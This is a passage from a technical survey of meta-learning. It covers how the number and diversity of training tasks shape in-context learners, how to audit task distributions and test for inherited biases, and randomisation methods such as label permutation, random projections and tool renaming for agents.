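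*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates two thresholds in the number of tasks that could explain the disagreement. The first arises because memorising takes longer as tasks are added, while the general method takes about the same time to form. The second probably arises from limited capacity, because a network can encode and retrieve only so many tasks. Larger networks should then be able to memorise more tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorisation in transformers with wider layers. A task set large enough for a small network to learn the general method may therefore be too small for a larger one.

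### The same amount of data from more tasks

Wang and colleagues, who built OmniRL, ran a comparable experiment in reinforcement learning. Their tasks were randomly generated environments with up to 16 states and five actions. They made four training sets, each with 128,000 sequences of experience, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 tasks. The number of sequences per task therefore ranged from 1,280 in the set with the fewest tasks to one in the set with the most.

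At each step of a sequence, the network had to predict the optimal action. If *L<sub>t</sub>* is its average loss after *t* steps in an environment, the normalised gain is

$$d_t = 1-\frac{L_t}{L_0}$$

Wang and colleagues trained each network for up to 80,000 iterations and measured its gain, the percentage by which its loss falls from its value at the first step, on training tasks and on unseen tasks from the same generator. For example, a network whose loss falls from 1.5 to 0.3 has a gain of 80%.

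| Training tasks | Best gain on training tasks | Best gain on unseen tasks | Iteration with the best unseen gain | Steps to 80% gain on training tasks | Steps to 80% gain on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | 2,000 | 880 | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | 14,000 | not reached | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 72,000 | 2,400 | 3,900 |
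| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 80,000 or later | 5,200 | 5,100 |

The entries marked "over" are incomplete because Wang and colleagues stopped those runs once performance on unseen tasks began to fall. Stopping early probably explains why the network trained on 1,000 tasks has the lowest gain on training tasks.

The network trained on 100 tasks learned to identify those tasks and little else. With 10,000 tasks, the gain on unseen tasks came close to the gain on training tasks. In all three sets of up to 10,000 tasks, however, performance on unseen tasks peaked and then declined while performance on training tasks kept improving, so monitoring only the training tasks would not have revealed the decline. The network trained on 128,000 tasks showed no such decline within 80,000 iterations.

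Increasing the number of training tasks from 10,000 to 128,000 barely changed the best gain on unseen tasks. Within this family of environments, the extra tasks mainly protected against over-training. The experiment cannot show whether they would also help in a different kind of environment, because the same generator produced every test task.

The gain is also a limited measure. It compares a network with its own first prediction, so a network that predicts well from the first step has little room to improve, and two networks with the same gain can have different final losses. It measures how well the network predicts optimal actions in recorded experience, not how much reward the network would earn by acting.

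### Broad learners are slower

On training tasks, the network trained on 10,000 tasks needed about 2,400 steps to reach a gain of 80%, while the network trained on 128,000 needed about 5,200. The second network has to learn from experience some of what the first can recall from training. It was also slower on unseen tasks, needing 5,100 steps compared with 3,900.

A short test can therefore favour the wrong learner. If the test had stopped after 3,000 steps and used tasks close to the training tasks, the 10,000-task network would have passed 80% and the 128,000-task network would not have. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare learners by their performance late in a long lifetime, and that scores over the first few episodes can mislead.

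This advice suits a researcher who wants to know whether a system can learn at all. Someone who will use the system on familiar tasks for short lifetimes has good reason to prefer the narrower learner, because stored assumptions are most valuable when there is little time to replace them, as with the short-lived slot machines and mazes.

### A training plateau that a skew can remove

A broader set of training tasks also makes meta-training harder. Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on 65,536 tasks made from Fashion MNIST, with all label permutations equally likely. The loss hardly fell for about 35,000 steps, then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network memorised small accidental biases in the training data and got slightly worse on unseen tasks.

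More tasks made the plateau longer. In runs of 50,000 steps, the networks generalised only if there were enough tasks to prevent memorisation but not so many that training ended during the plateau. A designer who stopped training during the plateau might wrongly conclude that the broad task set had failed. Larger batches shortened the plateau, and so did changing the optimiser to respond more strongly to very small gradients.

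Surprisingly, making the tasks less balanced also removed the plateau. Kirsch and colleagues used the same label permutation for a fixed share of each batch and random permutations for the rest. When that share was large enough, the network memorised the common permutation and then generalised without a plateau, even when the skew was heavy. In their main test of transfer between datasets, they used one permutation 90% of the time, across about 34 million tasks. A transformer trained this way on MNIST did as well on Fashion MNIST as one trained on Fashion MNIST itself.

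They describe the skew as a curriculum, in which an easy problem prepares the network for a harder one, but they do not know how this works. The memorising phase was temporary, although the skew apparently stayed in the data throughout training. An ideal Bayesian learner trained on that data would still try the common permutation first, so the trained network may keep a mild preference for it. A designer could make the permutations equally likely again once the network has begun to generalise.

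This seems to conflict with the two-context model of Chen and colleagues, where a much smaller skew trapped the policy throughout training. Feedback probably explains the difference, since the image classifier receives the correct label for every example, and supplying the correct action also removed the similar trap that Schaul and colleagues studied. A deliberate skew is therefore riskier in reward-based meta-training than in training by imitation or with correct labels.

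### Many similar tasks are not enough

Adding tasks removes a regularity from the training data only if the new tasks break it. In the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, the meaning of the labels varied between tasks but stayed fixed within each task's sequence, so even 17 million tasks did not train the network to handle a change partway through.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied the range of training tasks separately from their number. They again used linear regression, representing each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space. All training tasks lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. They drew a new task for every training sequence, so the number of tasks was not a limit.

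When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformer did well on new tasks inside the range and badly on tasks far outside it. Above 120 degrees, it did about equally well in every direction, including the one exactly opposite the centre of the range. With noisy data, the change came at about 135 degrees. Even with unlimited tasks, training produced a fully general learner only when the tasks were varied enough.

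The result is less impressive than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions a range of 120 degrees already contains about 94% of all directions, and 135 degrees contains more than 99%. The transformer had to fill only a small gap in its training, but an ideal Bayesian learner could not have filled it, because it would always choose a direction inside the range. Narrow training also led to faster learning, as usual. Transformers trained on ranges of up to 90 degrees beat least squares, the standard general method, when they had only a few examples from within their range.

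Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers on different combinations of angle and task number, from 4 to 2,048 tasks. Some memorised their tasks, some generalised only within the training range, and some generalised everywhere. Generalising everywhere required both many tasks and a wide range. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a threshold in the number of tasks remains when the training tasks are structured instead of evenly spread. This threshold does not depend on the choice of test tasks, so passing it is separate from having training tasks that resemble the test tasks.

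Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, tested the effect of task resemblance directly. Their learners, trained with two simplified methods related to MAML, had to decide whether a five-second ground recording contained an earthquake. The researchers simulated 243 tasks with different sources and underground structures, held out 102 that were unlike the rest, and made 35 test tasks from real earthquake recordings.

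They compared two ways of drawing the training tasks. Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance of being drawn. Diverse sampling grouped similar tasks and gave the groups equal weight, so near-duplicates came up less often. Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, because it favoured training tasks less like the test. It raised accuracy on the real recordings, where it favoured training tasks more like the test.

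Myren and colleagues conclude that training tasks' similarity to the test tasks matters more than their diversity. Their evidence is one comparison on each of two test sets, and they changed how often each task appeared without changing the number of tasks. Their conclusion does fit the Bayesian account, in which moving probability towards the true task helps and moving it away hurts. But a designer can use this only if they know something about the test tasks. Otherwise, a wide range of training tasks is safer because it leaves fewer tasks far from anything in training.

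### When training continues after the tasks change

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a different drawback of diversity. They built Banyan, a grid world in which an agent combines objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the grid and the name of the goal but has to learn the recipe. It trained on ten task distributions in turn, and its weights kept changing throughout. Each distribution had *n* layouts and *n* recipe structures.

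Diversity helped each time the distribution changed. Agents with a large *n* began each new distribution at about the success rate they had reached on the previous one. Over the whole sequence, however, moderate diversity worked best. With *n* = 16, the success rate at the end of a distribution rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With *n* = 256, it was 79% on the third and only 81% on the tenth.

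The agents with *n* = 256 were still learning. Their success on the first distribution rose from 77% to 93% by the end of the sequence, although they never trained on it again. Seth and colleagues infer that later training kept improving how the agents handled what the distributions had in common, but fitted them less well to each new one. They suspect that the features an agent learns first constrain what it learns later. The pattern also appeared with larger networks, with a transformer, with three methods designed for continual learning, and in a physics-based control domain called Kinetix. Most settings had only three training runs.

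Part of the difference may come from how much the agents had to learn in each distribution. At the greatest depth, a distribution with *n* = 16 has 256 combinations of layout and recipe structure, while one with *n* = 256 has 65,536. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the *n* = 256 agents eventually reached 93% on their first distribution, which was just as large.

Banyan's agents adapted to each new distribution by further training, as in the outer loop, so Banyan does not show that a learned learner with frozen weights suffers from too many training tasks. The result matters most for designers who meta-train in stages or plan to keep updating the weights in use, because a task set that gives the system a good start on new tasks may also leave it less able to specialise in them.

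## How to detect an inherited bias

Before training, a designer can audit the tasks for shared regularities, which the number and range of tasks do not reveal. After training, the designer can test whether the learner depends on those regularities. This test is needed because learners do not absorb every skew. In the two-context model of Chen and colleagues, for example, a 60–40 split did almost no harm.

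### Auditing the tasks

Suppose a task distribution consists of four slot machines. Each machine has three arms, each arm pays a fixed amount, and a lifetime is ten pulls.

| Machine | Share of lifetimes | Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays | Arm 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Arm 1 is the best arm in 70% of lifetimes, arm 2 in 20% and arm 3 in 10%. Entropy measures how evenly the best action is spread:

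$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the share of lifetimes in which action *a* is best. Entropy is zero if one action is always best, and 1.58 bits if all three are best equally often. These machines have an entropy of 1.16 bits, or 73% of the maximum, which makes the skew look milder than it is.

The score of the best policy that ignores all feedback shows the skew more clearly. That policy always pulls arm 1 and earns 7 per lifetime on average. The best learner earns 13.1 by starting with arm 1, trying arm 3 if arm 1 gives no reward, and moving to arm 2 if arm 3 gives none. Learning therefore adds 6.1 to the average. If this gap were close to zero, meta-training would barely favour learners over policies that ignore feedback.

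A histogram of returns shows where the incentive to learn comes from. Machine D appears in only 10% of lifetimes but accounts for 4.5 of the 6.1 points. If its good arm paid 1, as on the other machines, learning would add only 2.6. A histogram of single rewards shows that the best arm always pays at least 1 and no other arm pays more than 0.2, so a learner can recognise the best arm with a fixed threshold. Relabelling the arms at random in each lifetime would raise the entropy to its maximum and lower the feedback-free score to 4.9, but it wouldn't fix this problem because the reward sizes would stay the same.

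The audit should also look for near-duplicates, since four tasks that are nearly the same offer little more variety than one. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) categorises the many definitions of task similarity. Even two simple measures give different results for the four machines. The mean squared difference in payouts is 0.01 between A and B, 0.67 between A and C, and 8.67 between A and D, mostly because D pays more. If we compare only which arm is best, A and B are identical, and C and D are equally far from A.

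Comparing tasks by their best actions requires solving them first. *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023) avoids this by collecting data from each task with a random policy. It trains a model on one task's data and measures the model's error in predicting another's, separately for dynamics and rewards. However, a random policy may never reach the parts of a task that matter, such as a room behind a locked door.

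When an environment is too large to list the best action for every state, a designer can train ordinary policies on a sample of tasks and count the actions they choose. To estimate the feedback-free score, the designer can train the learner's own network with the current observation but without its memory or reward inputs. This second test would expose the problem in Kirsch and colleagues' world of hearts and traps, where the image alone is enough to collect hearts. Counting actions would miss the problem because the random positions make each direction best about equally often.

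### The Learned Policy Gradient's training tasks

Oh et al. published the settings of the 15 environments they used to train the Learned Policy Gradient, so anyone can audit them. Ten are grid worlds, where the learner collects objects. Each object has a reward, a probability of ending the episode and a probability of reappearing at each step. The other five are chains, where the first action determines the reward at the end.

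The grid worlds range from 5 by 7 to 13 by 13 squares, contain one to seven objects, and limit episodes to 50 to 2,000 steps, depending on the world. Object positions change from lifetime to lifetime in five of the worlds and from episode to episode in the other five. For each lifetime, the training program picks one of two action sets at random. One has nine moves, including staying put, and the other adds nine actions for collecting nearby objects.

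Every object is worth 1 or −1, as is the end of every chain, so a histogram of the meta-training rewards has bars only at −1, 0 and 1. The learned rule receives the reward as a number, but meta-training never included a reward of 10 or 0.1.

In the chains, the program picks the correct first action at random for each episode, so a policy that always starts with the same action earns about zero on average. A feedback-free policy that reads its observations can do better in at least one chain, where part of the observation shows which first action is correct. The Very Dense grid world has a similar weakness because its only object is always worth 1. A black-box learner trained there could go to the object without using the reward. This matters less for the Learned Policy Gradient, which trains a new policy in every lifetime.

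A less obvious regularity in the tables is that no grid world has a rewarding object that is more likely to end the episode than a harmful one. In six of the ten, some harmful objects are much more likely to end it. The learned rule receives a signal when an episode ends, so it could learn to treat that signal as evidence of a bad outcome. Two worlds where every object ends the episode weaken this regularity, as do the chains, which end after a fixed number of steps. Oh et al. also reset the rule's internal state at the end of each episode. This improved generalisation in preliminary experiments, which they attribute to making environment-specific patterns harder to exploit.

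### Testing the trained learner

The simplest test is to read the learner's action probabilities at the first step of a lifetime, before it has received any feedback. A strong preference can be correct, since the best learner for the four machines always starts with arm 1. How much evidence it takes to change the preference is more important.

A designer can detect an inherited bias by giving the network a scripted history, such as several failures of arm 1 in a row, and reading its probabilities for the next action. For simple tasks, the designer can compare the network with an ideal Bayesian learner. On the earlier two-armed machines, where arm 1 was better 95% of the time, the ideal learner switches after two failures. A network that switches only after ten has a stronger preference for arm 1 than its training tasks justify.

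Scripted histories also help test how a learner responds to changed rewards. If a learner builds its own history, a changed reward alters its next actions, and the histories soon differ in more than the rewards. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by using their fixed sets of earlier attempts. They also found that shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones, and that only attempts irrelevant to the task made performance worse. Improvement over a lifetime is therefore weak evidence that a learner uses the content of its experience.

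A learning curve that starts low and rises within a lifetime suggests that experience can overcome the learner's initial assumptions, while one that stays low suggests that it cannot. The curve can also fall. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) compared a simulated humanoid's performance before and after MAML's gradient step. In running directions where the policy was already poor, the step often made it worse.

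The remaining tests change one feature of a familiar environment:

| Change | Sign of an inherited bias | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the actions | Reward stays low to the end of the lifetime | The lifetime is too short to identify the actions |
| Swap the rewards of two objects | The learner keeps collecting the object that used to pay | The newly rewarded object is harder to reach |
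| Multiply all rewards by a positive constant | The learner's choices change | Extreme inputs disrupt the whole network |
| Remove the rewards from the input | Performance barely changes | The observation legitimately reveals the goal |
| Change the lifetime | The learner explores as if it had its old lifetime | The same strategy is best at both lengths |

The tester should make these changes separately, rather than together as in Kirsch and colleagues' shuffled control tasks, to be able to trace a failure to one of them. The tests should also cover several training runs, since a preference that varies from run to run probably did not come from the tasks.

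### Telling a bias from a harder task

A learner can do badly in a new environment because the environment is difficult. Suppose a learner was trained on machines whose two arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It will do worse if the probabilities change to 0.55 and 0.45, but so will any other learner, because the arms are harder to tell apart. Swapping the two probabilities makes the machine no harder for a learner with no preference between the arms, so a drop in performance after the swap suggests a bias.

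For most environments, the comparison requires a control learner trained from scratch. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define a consistency score for this purpose:

$$c=\frac{R_{\text{meta}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

*R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-trained learner's return after it has adapted to the new task, *R*<sub>scratch</sub> is the return of the control, a network of the same kind trained on that task alone, and *R*<sub>untrained</sub> is the return of the network with its random starting weights. A score of 1 means the meta-trained learner matches the control, and a negative score means it does worse than the untrained network.

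In their navigation tasks, a learner starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on the edge. Xiong and colleagues meta-trained learners on goals in one quarter of the circle and tested them on goals in the others. In one version the reward reflects the distance to the goal at every step, and in a sparse version it is zero unless the learner is close. They also trained a simulated cheetah to run at one range of speeds and tested it at others. These are the average scores on tasks outside the training range:

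| Learner | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| RL² with frozen weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RL² with further gradient training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

RL² with frozen weights scored −0.49, which means it did worse than an untrained network. A low score alone would not prove a bias, because RL² adapts for only a few episodes while the control trains for much longer. However, a shortage of time cannot explain why it did worse than an untrained network. RL² probably kept heading towards its training goals.

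Updating the weights does not always remove a bias. MAML scored zero in sparse-reward navigation because its policy explored only in the direction of its training goals and never received a reward to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues also compare how long each learner takes to reach its best performance. This measure can mislead by itself, because a learner that settles quickly on a poor solution looks fast, so the tester also needs to measure late performance. A learner that starts badly and then catches up with the control was held back by its assumptions only temporarily, but one that never catches up may be stuck with them.

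For a black-box learner with a short lifetime, a fairer control is a second learner of the same design, meta-trained on the test environments. It gets the same few episodes, so if it fails too, the lifetime is probably too short or the network too small. A hand-designed algorithm can also be a control.

Without a control, differences in task difficulty can even make a learner score higher on unseen tasks than on its training tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained a simulated ant to run at target speeds between 0 and 3. It did better at some unseen speeds near zero than at the faster speeds it had trained on, because standing nearly still is easy.

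### Changing the range of training goals

Mehta and colleagues also varied the task distribution in a simple navigation problem. A point starts at the centre of a square and moves towards a goal, and its reward depends on its distance from the goal. In the standard version, each coordinate of the goal lies between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained MAML on this range and three others, then tested it, after one gradient step, on goals with coordinates between −2 and 2.

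Training on the standard range generalised reasonably well, but even a small shift to ±0.3 ruined the average result. Training on the entire test range, ±2, did not help either. Of the five training runs with each range, all converged with the standard range, three with ±0.3, two with ±1 and one with ±2.

These results show how sensitive training was to the choice of tasks, but they are poor evidence of inherited bias. The learners trained on ±2 were not tested on an unfamiliar range, yet most of them still failed. Mehta and colleagues kept the original version's training settings, which may have suited only that version's range. Several learners also favoured goals in the top-left corner, although the training goals were spread evenly. This preference therefore probably arose in training, and an audit of the tasks would not have revealed it.

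Mirrored tasks revealed another unexplained preference. Humanoids trained to run in directions from 0 to 180 degrees scored 221 at 30 degrees, while those trained on the mirror-image range, from 180 to 360 degrees, scored 81 at 330 degrees. The two results should be similar, although the scores varied widely between runs. The training range mattered much less when an ant-like robot replaced the point in the navigation problem, so not every version of that problem is as fragile as the simple one.

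Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL² in two video games with randomly generated levels. In Heist, the learner collects keys to reach a gem. In Coinrun, it has to reach a coin. The original Coinrun required no exploration, so Alver and Precup placed the coin at either the far left or the far right. The learner had two episodes on each level, so it could use the first to find the target.

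In an experiment that trained learners on between 10 and 100,000 levels, it took about 10,000 to close the performance gap between training levels and new ones. With enough levels, the learner explored in the first episode and went straight to the target in the second. With the few hundred levels usually recommended for Coinrun and Heist, the gap was large in Coinrun. It was smaller in Heist, but only because the learner also did badly on its training levels, so a small gap is not enough to show that a learner generalises.

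The difficulty of the training levels mattered too. Learners trained only on easy levels of Heist could solve a mixture of easy and hard ones, but in Coinrun they needed mixed levels in training. Alver and Precup attribute this to the risk of exploring, because random movement is safe in Heist but can kill the learner in Coinrun before it finds anything useful for the second episode. Reaching the target earned a reward of 10 on every level of both games, so neither experiment tested whether the learner depended on the size of the reward.

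### Held-out robot tasks in 2026

Meta-World goes further by holding out whole families of tasks. In ML10, a robot arm trains on ten families, such as opening a door or pressing a button, and is tested on five others. The larger ML45 also holds out five.

In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) trained learners on recorded experience. Their best method succeeded in 83.5% of attempts on the ML10 training families but only 15.0% on the held-out ones. With ML45's wider training set, the success rate fell to 58.7% on training families and rose to 24.0% on held-out ones. The other methods they tested reached at most 5.5% on held-out families in ML10 and 18.3% in ML45.

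*METTA*, whose learner trains by interacting with the tasks, reports more than 50% success on the held-out families. The two results are not directly comparable, because METTA's learner gets up to 25 episodes on each task and is given the goal's coordinates. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 56.8% on ML10 and 37.5% on ML45, but its system fine-tunes on a few examples of each new task and learns by imitation rather than from reward.

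An experiment in *METTA* suggests that ML10 requires little learning. The system normally updates its memory by gradient descent during each episode. Turning off these updates greatly reduced success in a maze with a hidden goal, but made little difference on ML10, where the goal is visible and the learner mainly has to work out which task family it faces. Memory of earlier episodes did matter on ML10, since success on the held-out families stayed around 30% without it.

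Averages also hide large differences between task families. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025), MAML averaged 13.2% success on the held-out families. It closed a door in 42% of attempts, a task that resembles the training task of opening one, but never pulled a lever or placed an object on a shelf. The best method also varies by family. Of the seven methods compared in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025), RL² ranked first at opening a drawer but fourth at pulling a lever.

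A held-out task may also lie between the training tasks or beyond them. Nakhaei and colleagues tested both cases with simulated robots that had to move at a given speed. A robot finger did as well at speeds between its training ranges as within them. A walker's average return fell from 937 to 788 when its speed and body length went beyond the training ranges. Some of this drop may have occurred because the new tasks were harder, but the experiment had no control trained from scratch on them to test this.

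Even the held-out families share a great deal with the training families. Object and goal positions vary, but every task uses the same four action numbers, three for moving the hand and one for the gripper (*MATE*, 2026). Rewards in the current version also stay within the same range in every family. A learner could therefore depend on the order of the action numbers or the usual size of the rewards and still do well on every held-out family. To test for these biases, researchers would have to reorder the action numbers or rescale the rewards in the held-out tasks, then compare the learner's results with those of a control learner given the same changes.

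## Randomising the tasks one already has

A designer can prevent an inherited bias by making the same changes during meta-training that reveal it in a test, such as reordering the actions. If the actions come in a random order in every lifetime, an order stored in the network's weights would be wrong most of the time, so the network has to work out the order from experience. The designer can do this by randomly changing the existing environments, without building new ones.

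### Conditional entropy

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) explains which random changes have this effect. It studies classification tasks in which the learner receives a few labelled images, called the support set, and then has to label new ones. In reinforcement learning, the earlier experience in a lifetime serves the same purpose.

If dogs have label 0 and cats label 1 in every training task, a network can label new images correctly without using the support set, so it does not need to learn from examples. If the labels are swapped in half of the tasks, no fixed rule fits them all, and the network can tell which labelling applies only from the support set.

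Conditional entropy captures the difference. It measures how uncertain the label *Y* remains for someone who knows the image *X*:

$$\mathcal{H}(Y\mid X)=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

When labels are fixed, the conditional entropy of the label given the image is zero, because the image determines the label. Swapping two labels at random creates new tasks from the same examples and raises this entropy to one bit. Ordinary data augmentation leaves it unchanged. Rotating a picture of a dog produces a new example of the same task, but the label is still 0, and the network can still ignore the support set.

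Rajendran and colleagues call this second kind meta-augmentation. The designer draws a random key ε for each task and uses it to turn every label *y* into a new label *y*′. If each pair of image and new label could have come from only one key and one original label, then

$$\mathcal{H}(Y'\mid X)=\mathcal{H}(Y\mid X)+\mathcal{H}(\varepsilon)$$

The same key ε encrypts the labels of the support set and the new images. To label the new images, the learner has to extract at least *H*(ε) bits from the support set. For dogs and cats, there are two equally likely keys, so *H*(ε) is one bit. With five classes, there are 120 permutations and *H*(ε) is 6.9 bits, but the uncertainty about one image's label rises only from zero to 2.3 bits, because each possible label results from 24 of the permutations. The theorem's condition therefore fails for five classes, although the learner still needs the support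 set.

They tested the idea on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. MAML received one example from each of five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the training classes came in fixed groups with fixed labels, accuracy on the test set was 30.2%. Shuffling the labels within those groups raised it to 42.7%, and also regrouping the classes at random raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from shuffling the labels. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, MAML reached 98% even with fixed labels, so a regularity that a network could memorise does not always stop it from learning.

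For tasks with numerical answers, the designer can add the same random number to every answer in a task. In a test where the network had to estimate an object's orientation, adding a number chosen from only four values reduced MAML's mean squared error from 3.74 to 2.34. When the number could take any value in a range, MAML failed to fit even the training data well, so more randomness is not always better.

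Rajendran and colleagues also warn that a biased learner can give biased results even when its support set is unbiased. This can be hard to detect because the learning procedure is already biased before the model makes any prediction. For example, if the earlier coin predictor was trained on coins whose chance of heads followed the Beta(1, 5) distribution, its best prediction after three heads and three tails is a 33% chance of heads. Checking the six flips would not reveal the problem because they are balanced.

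### Random projections and permutations

A designer can randomise the inputs as well as the labels. Kirsch and colleagues made their scrambled MNIST tasks as follows, where *N* is the number of pixels in an image:

1. Draw a matrix *A* with *N* rows and *N* columns, taking each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*N*.
2. Draw a random permutation ρ of the ten labels.
3. Replace each image *x* with *Ax* and each label *y* with ρ(*y*), using the same *A* and ρ throughout the task.

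Multiplying by *A* is called a random projection. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the variance of 1/*N* keeps the inputs about the same overall size.

Suppose each image has two pixels and there are three labels. The first task uses the matrix with rows (0.5, −1.0) and (0.8, 0.3), and the second uses the matrix with rows (−0.6, 1.1) and (0.2, 0.4).

| Original image | Original label | Input in task 1 | Label in task 1 | Input in task 2 | Label in task 2 |
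|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.8) | 3 | (−0.6, 0.2) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (−0.5, 1.1) | 2 | (0.5, 0.6) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (−1.0, 0.3) | 1 | (1.1, 0.4) | 3 |

The inputs (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.6) are nearly the same, but the first has label 3 in task 1 and the second has label 1 in task 2. The network therefore cannot store a label for inputs like these. However, the projection preserves relations between the images. The image (1, 1) is the sum of the other two, and in both tasks its projection is the sum of their projections. Nearly identical images also stay close together, so the network can label a new image by comparing it with the labelled ones.

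### From digits to other images

The table compares Kirsch and colleagues' transformer, trained only on scrambled MNIST, with four other methods after 99 labelled examples. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. VSML is a learned learner with many small recurrent networks that share weights.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
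|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.70% | 62.24% | 53.39% | 19.40% | 14.58% |
| VSML | 79.04% | 68.49% | 54.69% | 24.09% | 17.45% |
| Gradient descent | 70.31% | 50.78% | 37.89% | 14.84% | 10.16% |
| MAML | 53.71% | 48.44% | 36.33% | 17.38% | 11.33% |
| LSTM | 25.39% | 28.12% | 18.10% | 12.11% | 11.07% |

The transformer's lead over gradient descent was largest on Japanese characters, at 15 percentage points. On the two sets of colour photographs, the transformer did only slightly better than guessing. Each score comes from 768 predictions, so the transformer's two-point lead over MAML on CIFAR10 could be due to chance.

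### Generally Learning Agents

*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023) extended this randomisation to reinforcement learning. It introduced Generally Learning Agents, which Kirsch also describes in *Automating AI Research*. As in algorithm distillation, a program records the learning history of an ordinary algorithm, here PPO. It then makes many randomised copies of this record. In each copy, one random matrix turns every observation into 64 numbers and another turns every action into 16. These fixed sizes let one network control robots with different numbers of sensors and motors.

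A transformer then learns to predict the actions in these copies. The record skips ahead, so that the transformer can learn to improve faster than PPO did. The transformer's policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta\left(a_i \mid s_i,\ \tau^{0},\ \tau^{+g},\ \tau^{+2g},\ \dots\right)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the current observation and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the action to predict. τ<sup>0</sup> is a stretch of experience from an early PPO policy, τ<sup>+g</sup> comes from the policy *g* updates later, and so on. In a small grid world, a larger gap *g* made the transformer learn faster. When all the target actions came from the best policy, the network memorised that policy because there was only one task.

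Kirsch first tested the method without projections on Ant-Dir, where a simulated four-legged robot must infer from its observations and rewards whether to walk forwards or backwards. A transformer trained on one direction improved in that direction but did not learn the other. One trained on both could adapt to either, although it sometimes chose the wrong direction and stuck to it. Kirsch suggests that it settled on a direction early and then followed familiar states regardless of the rewards. This looks like task identification, which is enough when there are only two training tasks.

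Another transformer was trained on randomly projected data from the Ant robot. Kirsch tested it on three control problems absent from training: Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; and a version of CartPole. It improved within its lifetime on all three. It tended to learn from less experience than PPO but levelled off at a much lower return. On HalfCheetah, where a robot that stands still earns about zero, its return rose but remained negative.

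The projections also lowered returns on Ant itself, from the thousands for a transformer trained without them to several hundred for one trained with them. Kirsch did not expect a transformer trained on plain Ant data to learn the other robots, but reports no scores for one, so the experiment does not show how much of the transfer came from the projections.

### Projections with some structure

The projections in these experiments were independent of one another. Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025), in *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use related projections instead. They draw a few random base matrices and build each projection by multiplying some of them in a particular order, with repeats allowed. Each product is as random as a single matrix, but products that begin with the same sequence of matrices have that part in common. A set of 256 projections needs 256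 base matrices if each projection is a single matrix, but only two if each is a product of eight.

Recurrent networks were trained on POPGym memory games, with one game held out for testing. On CartPole without velocity readings, related projections raised a network's best average score from 2.90 to 4.08. In a game where the player guesses whether the next card will be higher or lower, the score rose from 0.18 to 2.13. In a game where the player must remember the first card, it rose only from −4.88 to −4.48, a change that may be due to chance.

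The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Hayase and colleagues chose the word length with the best test score for each game, and these lengths ranged from two to eight letters. However, the new method still had a clear advantage in CartPole at the end of training, scoring 3.63 against 2.10. Less varied projections can therefore help, but the right amount of structure depends on the environment, which a designer may not know in advance.

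### Renaming tools for language models

Companies and researchers now use similar randomisation to train language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a search function. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes randomly changing, for every task, the tools' names and descriptions, the names and order of their parameters, the format of their results and how the model submits its answer.

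Models can depend heavily on such details. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tested a model that had learned to use a shopping website through two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" reduced its reward from 78.9 to 5.5. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses the same kind of test on two collections of environments. The goals, dynamics and rewards stay unchanged, and the environment returns an error if the agent uses an old name.

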